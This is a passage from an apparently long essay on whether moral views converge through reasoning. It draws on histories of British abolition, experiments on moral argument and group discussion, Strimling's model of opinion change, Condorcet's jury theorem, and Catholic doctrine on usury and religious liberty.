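In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams challenged the heroic story of abolition. He argued that profits from slavery had helped pay for Britain's early industry. In his account, once industry had outgrown the sugar colonies, the colonies' profits fell and their protected markets got in the way of free trade, so British capitalists turned against a system they no longer needed.

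Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had acted against its own economic interest. British ships carried more than half of the Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and the British West Indies produced more than half of the world's sugar in 1805. Most specialists now accept that the trade was flourishing when Parliament abolished it, and Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

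This refutes only part of Williams's account. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Williams's claims about the influence of free-market ideas have held up better than those about falling profits. Recent research also supports the view that wealth from slavery contributed to industrialisation. Sugar could also remain profitable for planters while becoming a smaller share of the British economy, which would leave fewer people with a reason to defend it.

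Figueroa and Fouka tested a version of this last idea. They collected about 12,000 petitions and compared 9,134 parishes, using coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow. Industrialising parishes petitioned more. On a surviving Manchester petition from 1806, manufacturers were the largest group of signatories and tended to sign first. Figueroa and Fouka then looked at the MPs who voted on the terms of emancipation in 1833.

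| MPs | Link to slave ownership | Position on abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialists | One MP | More favourable than others |
| Nobility | 7% | Somewhat less favourable, but not significantly so |
| Landed gentry | 15% | Roughly neutral |
| Merchants | 30% | Roughly neutral |

If money alone had decided the votes, merchants would have opposed abolition more than nobles did. Figueroa and Fouka suggest that values account for the difference. Industrialists used more words associated with fairness and preventing harm, even in speeches on other subjects, and nobles used fewer. Expected gains do not appear to explain industrialists' support for abolition, since MPs' views on free trade made little difference in the data.

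Counting words in speeches is a crude way to measure values, and the study cannot show how industrialists came to hold theirs. But it suggests that economic change could promote abolition without changing anyone's mind, by giving more power to people who already disliked slavery and had little to lose by ending it. To that extent, British policy changed because different people were in charge, rather than because the old elite had been persuaded by argument.

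### Anderson's case against armchair argument

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the history of abolition to argue that moral philosophers rely on the wrong methods. *Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) examines the American debate and concludes that traditional moral arguments did little to correct slaveholders' bias. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Slaveholders accepted both principles but denied that they ruled out slavery. Asking owners to imagine being enslaved failed for similar reasons. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, because many of them shared the slaveholders' beliefs about race, authority and the Bible, and those beliefs fit well with support for slavery.

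In an interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics, *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she starts her explanation from the view that the principles of right and wrong are those that everyone could agree to live by. What people can accept is partly a matter of fact, so nobody can discover it just by thinking. Powerful people are especially likely to get it wrong. They benefit from the existing rules and can ignore those who suffer under them, so they easily come to believe that everyone is content.

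Even opponents of slavery had this bias. Condorcet, the philosopher of progress, wanted women to have equal rights at once. He agreed that slavery violated the rights of slaves, but he proposed to free them over several decades, partly to spare their owners from ruin.

Anderson thinks that contention corrects such biases better. By contention she means the many ways people reject a rule and make it hard to enforce, including petitions, boycotts, strikes, escapes and revolts. Contention provides evidence as well as pressure. For example, slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than factory workers in the North. But enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Anderson compares contention to blinding in medical trials because both make a conclusion more reliable by removing a known source of error, though neither guarantees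 that the conclusion is true.

The other half of her method is what she calls experiments in living, in which people try out a principle and see whether they can live with the results. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats the labour systems that replaced slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as such experiments. White abolitionists often expected freed people to keep working much as before, but for wages. Freed people disputed the terms, and in all three countries they won more freedom than many abolitionists' principles would have given them. Their conduct also partly corrected racist beliefs about them.

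But the participants can disagree about what such an experiment has shown. Planters had predicted that free workers would not keep the sugar estates going, and Brown thinks they were largely right. A planter could call this result a failure, while a family that had left the estate to farm its own land could call it a success. We can't choose between them from experience alone, because we also have to decide whether emancipation was meant to produce sugar or freedom.

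Contention has a similar problem. White Southerners also organised in huge numbers and fought a war to show that they could not accept abolition. Anderson can answer that they were defending their own power over others, which is the bias that contention is supposed to correct. This answer is good, but it relies on a moral judgement about whose refusal should count, and abstract argument is one way to defend that judgement.

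Anderson's evidence is strongest for slaveholders, who had the most to lose. Most of the British public had no slaves, and the campaign won many of them over with pamphlets, sermons and testimony. Argument and contention also worked together. William Lloyd Garrison, who became the leading white abolitionist in America, changed his mind after meeting articulate Black Americans. He wrote that a speech by Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, made him hate slavery more intensely than ever. Douglass was making an argument, but his listeners also knew that he had risked his life to reject the system he described.

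### Honour, security and a free press

Kwame Anthony Appiah agrees that argument was not enough, but credits honour instead of contention. In *The Honor Code* (2010) he points out that the main arguments against the slave trade were familiar long before Parliament acted on them. He thinks the change came when Britons began to see the trade as a disgrace to their country. British workers had a further reason to take offence, because slavery treated the manual labour they lived by as fit only for slaves.

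Appiah's account of honour fits Brown's evidence that opposing the slave trade became a way to show virtue in the 1780s. It also helps explain why people acted on a belief they already held. But honour could also support slavery. Gentlemen in the American South tied theirs to owning slaves, and many Southerners considered Northern criticism an insult. Something else must explain why honour came to favour abolition in Britain, possibly moral argument, religion or rivalry with the newly independent Americans.

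Buchanan and Powell, who count the recognition of Africans as moral equals as a form of moral progress, place more weight on background conditions. They think people who face violence, disease or scarcity tend to restrict their concern to their own group, while people who feel secure can more easily extend it to others. Literacy and a free press then let them learn about distant suffering and compare arguments. Britons at the time of abolition were safer and more literate than most people in history, and they were free to publish attacks on the slave trade. Southern US states, by contrast, suppressed antislavery writing and made it a crime to teach slaves to read.

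These conditions helped but were not sufficient. The Dutch were also rich, literate and largely Protestant, and had long printed what other countries banned. Yet abolitionism gained little support in the Netherlands, which kept slavery in its colonies until 1863. Britain also passed the 1807 act during a long war with France, which had threatened to invade only a few years earlier. Security may explain why a movement could arise in Britain, but it doesn't explain the lack of one in the Netherlands.

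### Could slavery have survived?

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that legal slavery might have lasted to the present day. Machines would not necessarily have made it useless. Farmers in the American South did not widely mechanise the cotton harvest until after the Second World War, and owners have always used slaves for domestic service and sex as well as field work. Athenians also used them as craftsmen, bankers and civil servants. Liberal ideas would not necessarily have undermined slavery either, since people can tolerate an inconsistency for a very long time. After emancipation, Mississippi set up a prison farm in 1901 that closely resembled a cotton plantation, and Nazi Germany, an advanced industrial state, used about 11 million forced labourers.

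Some critics think MacAskill dismisses the economic explanation too quickly. Logos' *What We Owe the Past* criticizes him for citing the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn described his own findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. The criticism is fair, but it barely weakens the argument about contingency, because slavery could have helped finance British industry and still have remained profitable for a long time.

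Historians disagree more about whether ideas made abolition likely. David Eltis thinks once people in north-western Europe believed in equal rights, consistency pushed them towards opposing slavery. Brown doubts that ideals would have been enough without the American Revolution. During that conflict, British writers blamed American planters for slavery and Americans blamed British merchants, so each side had a motive to discuss a subject both had preferred to ignore. The loss of the American colonies also left Britain with a smaller slaveholding lobby. Michael Taylor argues that even after 1807, emancipation could have taken decades longer than it did. Thomas Fowell Buxton, one of the campaign's leaders, reportedly said in 1824 that he would be satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years.

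Brown has given different accounts of how much luck was involved. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes were "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that today's consensus was not inevitable. The two statements are easier to reconcile if we separate the movement's origin from its success. He finds it surprising that a movement began at all, but thinks that once it existed and kept trying, some kind of law against slavery became much more likely.

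The early abolitions were too closely connected to count as independent evidence that Eltis is right. Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolitionist society after meeting Clarkson in London, and much of the world later abolished slavery under pressure from Europeans. With only one wave of abolition to study, nobody can estimate how likely it was. We can be fairly confident that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, since it was legal in Saudi Arabia until 1962. The claim that it could have lasted indefinitely is much more speculative.

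### Abolition and the five-step inference

Abolition is strong evidence for the first two steps of the inference to convergence. Moral views about slavery changed almost everywhere, and nearly any moral theory that gives weight to human suffering or freedom implies that they improved. Even Brown, who rejects the idea of inevitable progress, calls the worldwide legal ban an unqualified good.

The evidence partly supports the third step, that reasoning was a main cause. Without moral argument, it is hard to explain why Quakers expelled slaveholders or why so many Britons demanded a reform that raised the price of their sugar. But reasoning worked best on people who had little to lose by agreeing. To succeed, it needed a divided political elite, a new class with money and influence, and resistance from the people slavery harmed.

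The American South is a serious problem for the fourth step, that reasoning has the same effect whatever the starting point. White Southerners read the same Bible as Northerners and had heard the abolitionists' arguments for decades, yet many responded by developing a more ambitious defence of slavery, as a Christian institution that was kinder than the free labour market. The case shows that decades of public debate can leave two literate societies further apart. It doesn't prove that fully informed people would disagree, because White Southerners also held false racist beliefs. Ryrie says that no serious Protestant defended slavery after the war, but by then the Union army had ended it by force.

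As for the fifth step, some conditions that helped abolitionists will not be present in every future case. Enslaved people could escape, publish their stories and fight. Britain could buy out the owners for a large but affordable sum, and was then powerful enough to impose its new policy on weaker states. An equally powerful country with worse values could have spread its values just as widely.

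## How argument changes moral views, alone and in groups

Abolitionists won over many people who had little to lose by agreeing with them, but very few slaveholders. Researchers have since studied how an argument changes one person's moral views, and what happens when people argue with each other. Most experiments last between a few minutes and a few months, so they are better evidence of how reasoning can change moral views than of how it changed them over centuries.

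### Consistency reasoning

In *A Better Ape* (2022), the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell credit much of moral progress to what they call consistency reasoning. A person treats two cases differently, looks for a morally relevant difference between them, finds none, and revises one of the judgments. The person needs no general theory of ethics, only a dislike of treating like cases differently, which Kumar and Campbell think most people have.

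One of their examples is the decline of hostility towards gay people. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and about 70% in the early 2020s. Consistency reasoning could produce such a change. A woman might approve of marriage for straight couples but not for gay ones, and then learn from her brother that he is gay and has lived with the same man for ten years. She now judges his relationship and her own differently, though they look alike. She might say that marriage is for raising children, but she has never objected when a couple in their seventies married. She might say that gay couples don't stay together, but her brother and his partner have. Once she runs out of differences to point to, she can either change her mind about gay marriage or keep both judgments and admit that she has no good reason for one of them.

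The argument depends heavily on what she has learned about her brother. Kumar and Campbell think consistency reasoning leads to progress only when people have accurate beliefs about those they exclude and about how much exclusion harms them. They also think people need a society where they can reason together.

The woman could become equally consistent by deciding that couples in their seventies shouldn't marry either. Paulo (2019) writes in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* that most ethicists who reason from cases are not very explicit about how they resolve such conflicts. Campbell and Kumar would give up the less tenable judgment, but which judgment is less tenable depends on what else a person believes. Heng (2024) adds in *Moral change* that people check a new moral view against their most central values before they endorse it. Someone whose church is central to her life might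 follow every step of the argument and still reject its conclusion. Two careful people could therefore resolve the same conflict by revising different judgments, as they could with reflective equilibrium.

Kumar and Campbell's experimental evidence comes from trolley problems, in which someone can save five people but one other person will die as a result. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked people to rate two versions, one in which the agent kills the person through direct physical contact, such as a push, and one in which the person dies as a side effect of an action such as switching a trolley to another track. People who read the pushing case first were more likely to give both cases the same rating. Kumar and Campbell infer that these people saw no relevant difference and matched their second answer to their first.

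In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) are unconvinced, because other psychologists have explained the same result without consistency reasoning and the effect was only about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is far smaller than a change from "gay couples should not marry" to "they should". Small effects could add up if people reasoned about an issue often and each change lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed people over time to test this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* treats the influence of order as a lapse of clear thinking to which even professional philosophers are prone. If Kumar and Campbell are right that it reflects consistency reasoning, such reasoning could hinder convergence, because people who met the same cases in a different order could end up with different views.

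Historical examples also leave cause and effect unclear. To show that contact with gay people led Americans to reason their way to acceptance, we would need to know that the people who learned more were the ones who changed their minds, and that they learned first. But gay people probably come out more readily to relatives who already seem tolerant, so the change of mind may have come first. Education or the wish to fit in could also have led people both to learn more and to become more accepting. Rehren and Blunden conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning directly causes moral progress.

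They use "directly" to mean that many people reason their way to better views for themselves. Their criticism doesn't rule out an indirect route, in which a few people reason and the rest follow them out of respect, conformity or legal pressure. Thomas Clarkson's prize essay fits the indirect route better, since most people who signed petitions against the slave trade had not done his research. Either route requires people to publish what they think. The online essay *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress* gives the example of Jeremy Bentham, who wrote several essays against the criminalisation of sodomy but published none of them in his lifetime because he expected ridicule.

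### Singer and the demand for impartial reasons

The philosopher Peter Singer made a more ambitious claim in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), that reasoning can lead people to extend moral concern beyond their own group. He started from disputes within a group. Someone who wants the others to accept what he does can't just say that it benefits him, because it may not benefit them. He has to give a reason they could accept from a neutral position, which means counting his own interests no more than theirs. He or anyone else can then ask why the group's interests should count more than outsiders'. Singer thought the only stable answer was to give equal weight to the interests of every being that has interests, including animals. He compared reasoning to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go.

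A person can get off this escalator without contradicting himself. He might say that he owes reasons only to people who can demand them, or that belonging to his group is itself a relevant difference. Singer would call this arbitrary, and he may be right, but that is a moral criticism, not a logical one. The social pressure to give reasons also weakens as the circle grows beyond neighbours, because foreigners are rarely there to ask for them and animals can't ask.

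Singer's claim suggests that universal moral language should have spread as societies came to rely more on reason. Jetter (2025), in *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism*, counted such language in 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 in American and British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. It became markedly less frequent in all of these, and in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books too. Words about reason did correlate with purely universal moral words, as Singer would expect. Word counts are a weak test, though, because people may stop writing about the brotherhood of man once they take it for granted, and the kinds of books publishers sell have changed a great deal since 1800.

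### Rationalisation

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgment it seems to support. He and his colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and who feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, saying they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and compared the reasoner to a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge seeking the truth.

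Later researchers disputed what the dumbfounded students were thinking. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many people who hear the story don't believe the siblings could be sure of avoiding harm. If so, these people do have a reason for their judgment, which the interviewer dismissed.

In a Swedish experiment, *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall and colleagues asked 160 people to mark on a paper form how far they agreed with moral statements. The researchers then used a concealed trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed with a claim now appeared to have rejected it. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier, so those arguments could not have caused their original answers.

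People may also choose arguments for their effect on others. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes a study by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues on debates about women's control of their bodies, such as those over abortion and sex work. The researchers found that people often appealed to harm strategically, to support a position they already held.

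In their review *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, May and Kumar (2018) conclude that both reasoning and emotion influence moral judgment, and that there is growing evidence that the two interact. But telling people to think harder doesn't seem to change much. Rehren reviewed experiments that encouraged or prevented reflection, mostly in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Most of the experiments found no significant effect on moral judgment. By contrast, Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a newer study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, though no more sensitive to consequences.

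### Judging other people's arguments

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, accepts that people reason like lawyers when they defend their own views. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), he and Dan Sperber explain this by proposing that reasoning evolved for conversation, where people need to persuade others and avoid being fooled. Listeners need to be more careful than speakers, who can be lazy and one-sided because listeners will object to a bad argument.

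Mercier and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to solve reasoning problems and justify their answers, then to assess other people's justifications, with one of their own secretly included. More than half of those who didn't recognise their own argument rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid. Groups can benefit from this. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a well-known logic puzzle about turning over cards, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of small groups.

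Haidt also thought that people could change one another's minds by giving reasons, so his theory is closer to this one than it first appears. The two differ more on how well the process works. Anyone can check the solution to the card puzzle once somebody explains it. But in a moral dispute, people may recognise a bad argument and still have no way to check which conclusion is right, so the groups' success with logic is only indirect evidence about ethics.

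### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

The best experiments on real moral arguments were done at the University of California, Riverside. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat cannot justify the suffering of animals on factory farms, then discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. The researchers later surveyed the students and obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of them had bought on campus.

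Before the study, Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected the meat class to change what students bought, but their coauthor Schwitzgebel did not. He had found in earlier research that ethics professors behave no better than other professors on measures ranging from donating blood to stealing library books. He was wrong about the students, who bought less meat after the class.

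This first experiment did not establish what had changed the students' minds. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and over half of the students had watched at least part of an optional video with footage from factory farms. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the class with 730 students and both vegetarian and non-vegetarian teaching assistants, and showed the video to only about half of the students.

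| Group | Agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | Share of purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, meat class | 43% after | 52% to 45% |
| 2017, charity class | 29% after | 52% to 52% |
| 2019, meat class with film | 35% before, 51% after | 51% to 37% |
| 2019, meat class without film | 37% before, 56% after | 50% to 47% |
| 2019, students not in the courses | Not surveyed | 52% to 53% |

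The film made no detectable difference to what students believed, so the reading and discussion were enough to change opinions. It may have made more difference to what they ate. Among students who had not seen it, meat purchases of all sizes fell slightly, but the fall in the share of larger purchases that contained meat could easily have been chance. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class, too few to separate the effects of the argument and the film with any confidence.

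Students may also have influenced one another during the discussions. Before leaving, they could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who did ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One teaching assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Students' beliefs were also only weakly related to what they bought. After the class, meat was in 20% of the purchases of students who thought eating it was unethical, and in 26% of the purchases of those who did not.

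The change may not last. In a similar study at Occidental College, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante taught economics students about the effects of meat on climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because they thought students' opinions on it were unstable. A well-known argument by a skilled philosopher failed to persuade students in the charity class, which was included only for comparison and taught in the same way at the same university. In the article they read, Singer argued that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Students who had read and discussed it were less willing to say that they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries than students who had discussed meat. They may have resented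 the argument or realised how demanding it was.

### Which opinions gain ground

Pontus Strimling and colleagues modeled how arguments could change a whole society's moral views even if each argument rarely changes anyone's mind. They drew on surveys in which nearly everyone says that harm, fairness and liberty matter to their moral judgments, while mostly conservatives say the same of loyalty, authority and purity. In the model, an opinion has an "argument advantage" if people can defend it better than its opposite by appealing to harm, fairness and liberty.

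Suppose a fraction *q* of the population are liberals and the rest are conservatives. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion with the advantage, and let *m* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c* be its share in the whole population. In each period, a person has a small chance *d* of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If the two disagree, the listener switches with probability *s*. The exception is a liberal who already holds the advantaged opinion, who gives it up only with probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage, from 0 to 1. The changes in one period are then:

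change in *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*m* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *m*)]

change in *c* = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

For example, suppose half the population is liberal, opinion in both camps is evenly divided, the advantage is 0.5 and *ds* is 0.1. In the first period, support rises by 1.25 percentage points among liberals and does not change among conservatives. In the second, it rises by about 0.06 points among conservatives, because they now hear the advantaged opinion slightly more often than its rival. Conservatives keep following liberals with a lag, although no argument on either side especially appeals to them.

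In 2019 the Swedish researchers compared the model with 44 years of American surveys on 74 moral issues. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that the argument advantage explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinions changed. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* says that opinion on same-sex marriage, for example, changed fast because supporters appealed to fairness and opponents to authority and purity. Change was slower on euthanasia, where both sides have powerful arguments.

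A theory can fit old data by luck, so Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published forecasts in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* before the next survey came out. They got the direction of change right for 68% of 60 opinions, compared with about half for guessing. Their worst misses concerned race, policing and free speech for people who call for a military overthrow of the government. Americans had just lived through the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol. Without 14 questions related to those events, the forecasts were right 76% of the time.

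The model also predicted changes in opinion fairly well outside the United States. In *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues examined 33 issues in 94 societies and found a correlation of 0.63 between argument advantage and change in opinion. On average, the odds that a person considered homosexuality justifiable nearly doubled every ten years. Opinions moved faster in societies where people relied more on harm and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. These differences in speed could explain part of the divergence in the World Values Survey.

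The model got some important cases wrong. Arguments from harm, fairness and liberty favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration created practical worries that the model leaves out. In another case from their data, which they do not discuss, acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly in the 35 countries with data, although the balance of arguments was clearly against it.

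It is also uncertain whether the arguments cause the changes. The researchers measured argument advantage by asking people today which arguments suit which opinions, and people may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for a cause that is already winning. Two findings make that possibility less likely. People who reject an opinion give it about the same score as people who hold it. Jansson and Strimling tested the mechanism by giving 375 people short arguments on nine issues. The arguments for same-sex marriage included that a ban is discrimination and that stable couples make a stable society. As the model assumes, arguments from harm and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity moved conservatives.

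If the model is right, it explains why opinions converge, but not why they should converge on the truth. The equations don't depend on which opinion is correct. In a society where everyone cared about purity and only a minority cared about harm, the same process would spread the opinions that purity supports. To count the trend as progress, we need a separate reason to think that harm, fairness and liberty are the right things to care about.

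### Mixed groups and like-minded groups

Political scientists have tested discussion on a larger scale with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, talks in small moderated groups and questions experts. In September 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. A comparison group that did not attend answered the same survey questions.

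Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the issues that had divided them most. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive proposals from their own side, such as giving every newborn child a government savings bond, where support fell from 62% to 21%. Participants also came to dislike the other party less. Many of the issues were questions of policy more than of basic moral principle, so people may have changed their minds about costs and consequences while keeping the same values.

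Discussion among people who already agree can move them further from those who disagree. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited 63 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The participants discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups, each drawn from a single city. Afterwards, the people from Boulder were more liberal on all three issues and those from Colorado Springs were more conservative, even in their anonymous answers. Views within each group had also become more alike.

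Psychologists call this group polarisation and usually give two explanations for it. In a group that leans one way, most of the new arguments people hear support that side. Members also want the others to think well of them, so they move towards, or a little beyond, what the group seems to admire. On the first explanation, a person could weigh every argument fairly and still become more extreme, because most of the new arguments favoured one side.

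The two events differed in several ways besides the mixture of opinions. The Dallas groups had moderators and briefing papers, while those in Colorado tried to reach a joint verdict, which probably increased the pressure to agree. We can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered most. Moving towards the middle also isn't always an improvement. An American deliberative poll in 1850 would probably have excluded slaves, and it might have brought abolitionists and slaveholders closer together by persuading both to accept slavery with milder punishments.

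### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to justify trusting large groups. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each person independently has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of the probabilities of every result in which more than half of the voters are right:

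*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 57% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 84%, and with 1,001 it is over 99.9%. If *p*, each voter's chance of being right, is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

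Whether the theorem supports optimism about moral progress depends on how often individuals are right about moral questions. If ordinary people are even slightly better than a coin, a view that wins the support of millions is almost certainly correct. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. Most people in a society that accepts slavery may have absorbed the same false beliefs about the people it enslaves, in which case adding more of them to the vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

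People's mistakes also need to be independent, and a shared bias can defeat the theorem even when the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong. For example, a culture might help people on 70% of questions, giving each person a 70% chance of being right, and mislead them on the other 30%, giving each only a 20% chance. The average chance is still 55%. But a majority of 101 people would almost always be right on the first set of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so it would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 84% if their mistakes were independent. Adding more voters would not help. Reading the same books and listening to the same preachers can make people's mistakes overlap in this way.

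We can't tell from the size of a majority whether its members are reliable. Suppose 101 people with no shared bias vote 60 to 41 for an option that we had thought equally likely to be right or wrong. If each person has a 55% chance of being right, the odds after the vote are about 45 to 1 that the option is right, but if each has a 45% chance, they are about 45 to 1 that it is wrong. To know which case we are in, we need other evidence of how reliable people are on this kind of question, and in ethics their reliability is usually what is in dispute.

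The theorem also requires a correct answer, because *p* is the probability of choosing it. If two friends vote on whether to have tea or coffee, and only their tastes matter, there is no correct answer and *p* has no meaning. A moral realist can apply the theorem to ethics without this difficulty, but an anti-realist must first choose some other standard of correctness. If that standard is what people would endorse after reflection, their reflection must also lead to a single answer. Anyone who uses the theorem to show that moral views will converge on the truth is therefore assuming that there is a truth, or something close to one.

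Discussion can raise *p* by spreading information and exposing bad arguments, but it also makes people's errors less independent. The Dallas groups may have gained more from discussion than they lost. In Boulder and Colorado Springs, the growing agreement within each group gave its members little new evidence that they were right, though it may well have felt like confirmation.

### When argument brings people together

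Arguments seem to change minds most easily when people do not yet hold a firm view and would not have to give up much. Meat was a fairly good subject in both respects, since a student could agree that eating it was wrong and still buy it. By contrast, Luttrell and Togans (2021) report that the more people see one of their opinions as a moral matter, the less they change it in response to persuasive arguments or group pressure. This resistance protects good moral views as well as bad ones. It also means that people are least willing to reconsider many of the opinions that a theory of moral progress most needs to explain.

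To move closer together, people who disagree must also hear the other side and care about some of the same things, so more discussion is not enough by itself. In two large American surveys, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who often discussed politics were more likely to hold liberal opinions than liberals who seldom did. Among conservatives, there was little connection. If discussion caused this difference, more of it could widen the gap between liberals and conservatives, at least at first. Strimling also told Nautilus that good arguments have an effect only where people are discussing the question, and that a government or a church can often prevent such discussion.

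Moral discussions may leave out the people with the most to say. In Mercier's account, listeners catch a speaker's mistakes because their interests and information differ from the speaker's. A group of slaveholders, who shared an interest in slavery, would therefore have left many bad arguments for it unchallenged. Anderson's work on moral bias gives a reason to include the people a practice harms, and some philosophers now propose designing moral inquiry to account for this.

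Convergence therefore depends on where people start. The woman who changed her mind about gay marriage already believed that love and loyalty between partners mattered, and her brother's life gave her a reason to apply that belief more widely. Someone who thought marriage existed only to continue the family line could hear the same facts, reason without error, and have no inconsistency to resolve.

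## How religion, politics and civil society change moral views

People take many of their moral views from their religion, their country's laws and the people they live among. When a church revises a doctrine or a parliament passes a law, it can change the views of millions of people who never considered the arguments. Whether such a change can be credited to reasoning depends on where the new view came from, who could object to it, and whether their objections made any difference.

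### Catholic teaching on usury

Christians have long taught that God made every human being in his own image, yet for most of their history they accepted slavery. The American judge and historian John T. Noonan (1999), in *Experience and the Development of Moral Doctrine*, concludes that a universal principle isn't enough. In his account, Catholic moral teaching on usury, among other subjects, changed when particular events showed theologians what their principles required.

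By the twelfth century the Church understood usury as any profit on a loan. A council condemned it in 1139, and in 1186 Pope Urban III read Jesus's words "Lend freely, hoping nothing thereby" as a command. Even intending to profit was a mortal sin, and a lender who wanted forgiveness had to give the profit back. Noonan suspects the rule was popular in farming communities, where a lender made money whether or not the harvest failed.

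The rule covered only loans. An investor could put money into a merchant's business and share the profits, because he would also share any losses. In the sixteenth century, theologians at the University of Tübingen defended letting such an investor insure himself against loss, which made his return very like interest. Others argued that a lender could charge for the profit he would have made by investing the money elsewhere. Popes rejected several of these exceptions, but the theologians' views prevailed. In 1745 Benedict XIV's *Vix pervenit* still condemned any gain on a loan, however small the gain or rich the borrower, but accepted that a lender might have legitimate grounds, separate from the loan itself, for asking for more than he had lent. By the nineteenth century, Rome was telling confessors not to disturb penitents who earned interest.

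Reasons clearly mattered here. Merchants, bankers and missionaries to China described transactions for which the rule seemed wrong, and theologians worked out whether the grounds for the rule applied to those transactions. *The Legal Tradition and the Tradition of the Church* (1999), a reply to Noonan, describes the result as a narrower form of the old rule: lending at interest is always wrong in precapitalist cultures. But Noonan says that the lenders' experience was decisive. A peasant in debt had much less chance of being heard by a theologian, so the process could have reached the same result even if interest had done borrowers great harm.

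### Catholic teaching on religious liberty

While Rome was persecuting Christians, the Christian writer Lactantius condemned religious persecution as contrary to human law. His pupil Constantine became emperor and used the state to enforce Christian orthodoxy. In 1184 Pope Lucius III decreed that the Church should leave unrepentant heretics to the state for execution. Thomas Aquinas later considered the objection that God is always ready to forgive. He replied that the Church, unlike God, does not know who is sincere, so it should presume that a heretic who relapses after being forgiven has not truly repented. His careful answer helped to justify killing people for their beliefs for centuries.

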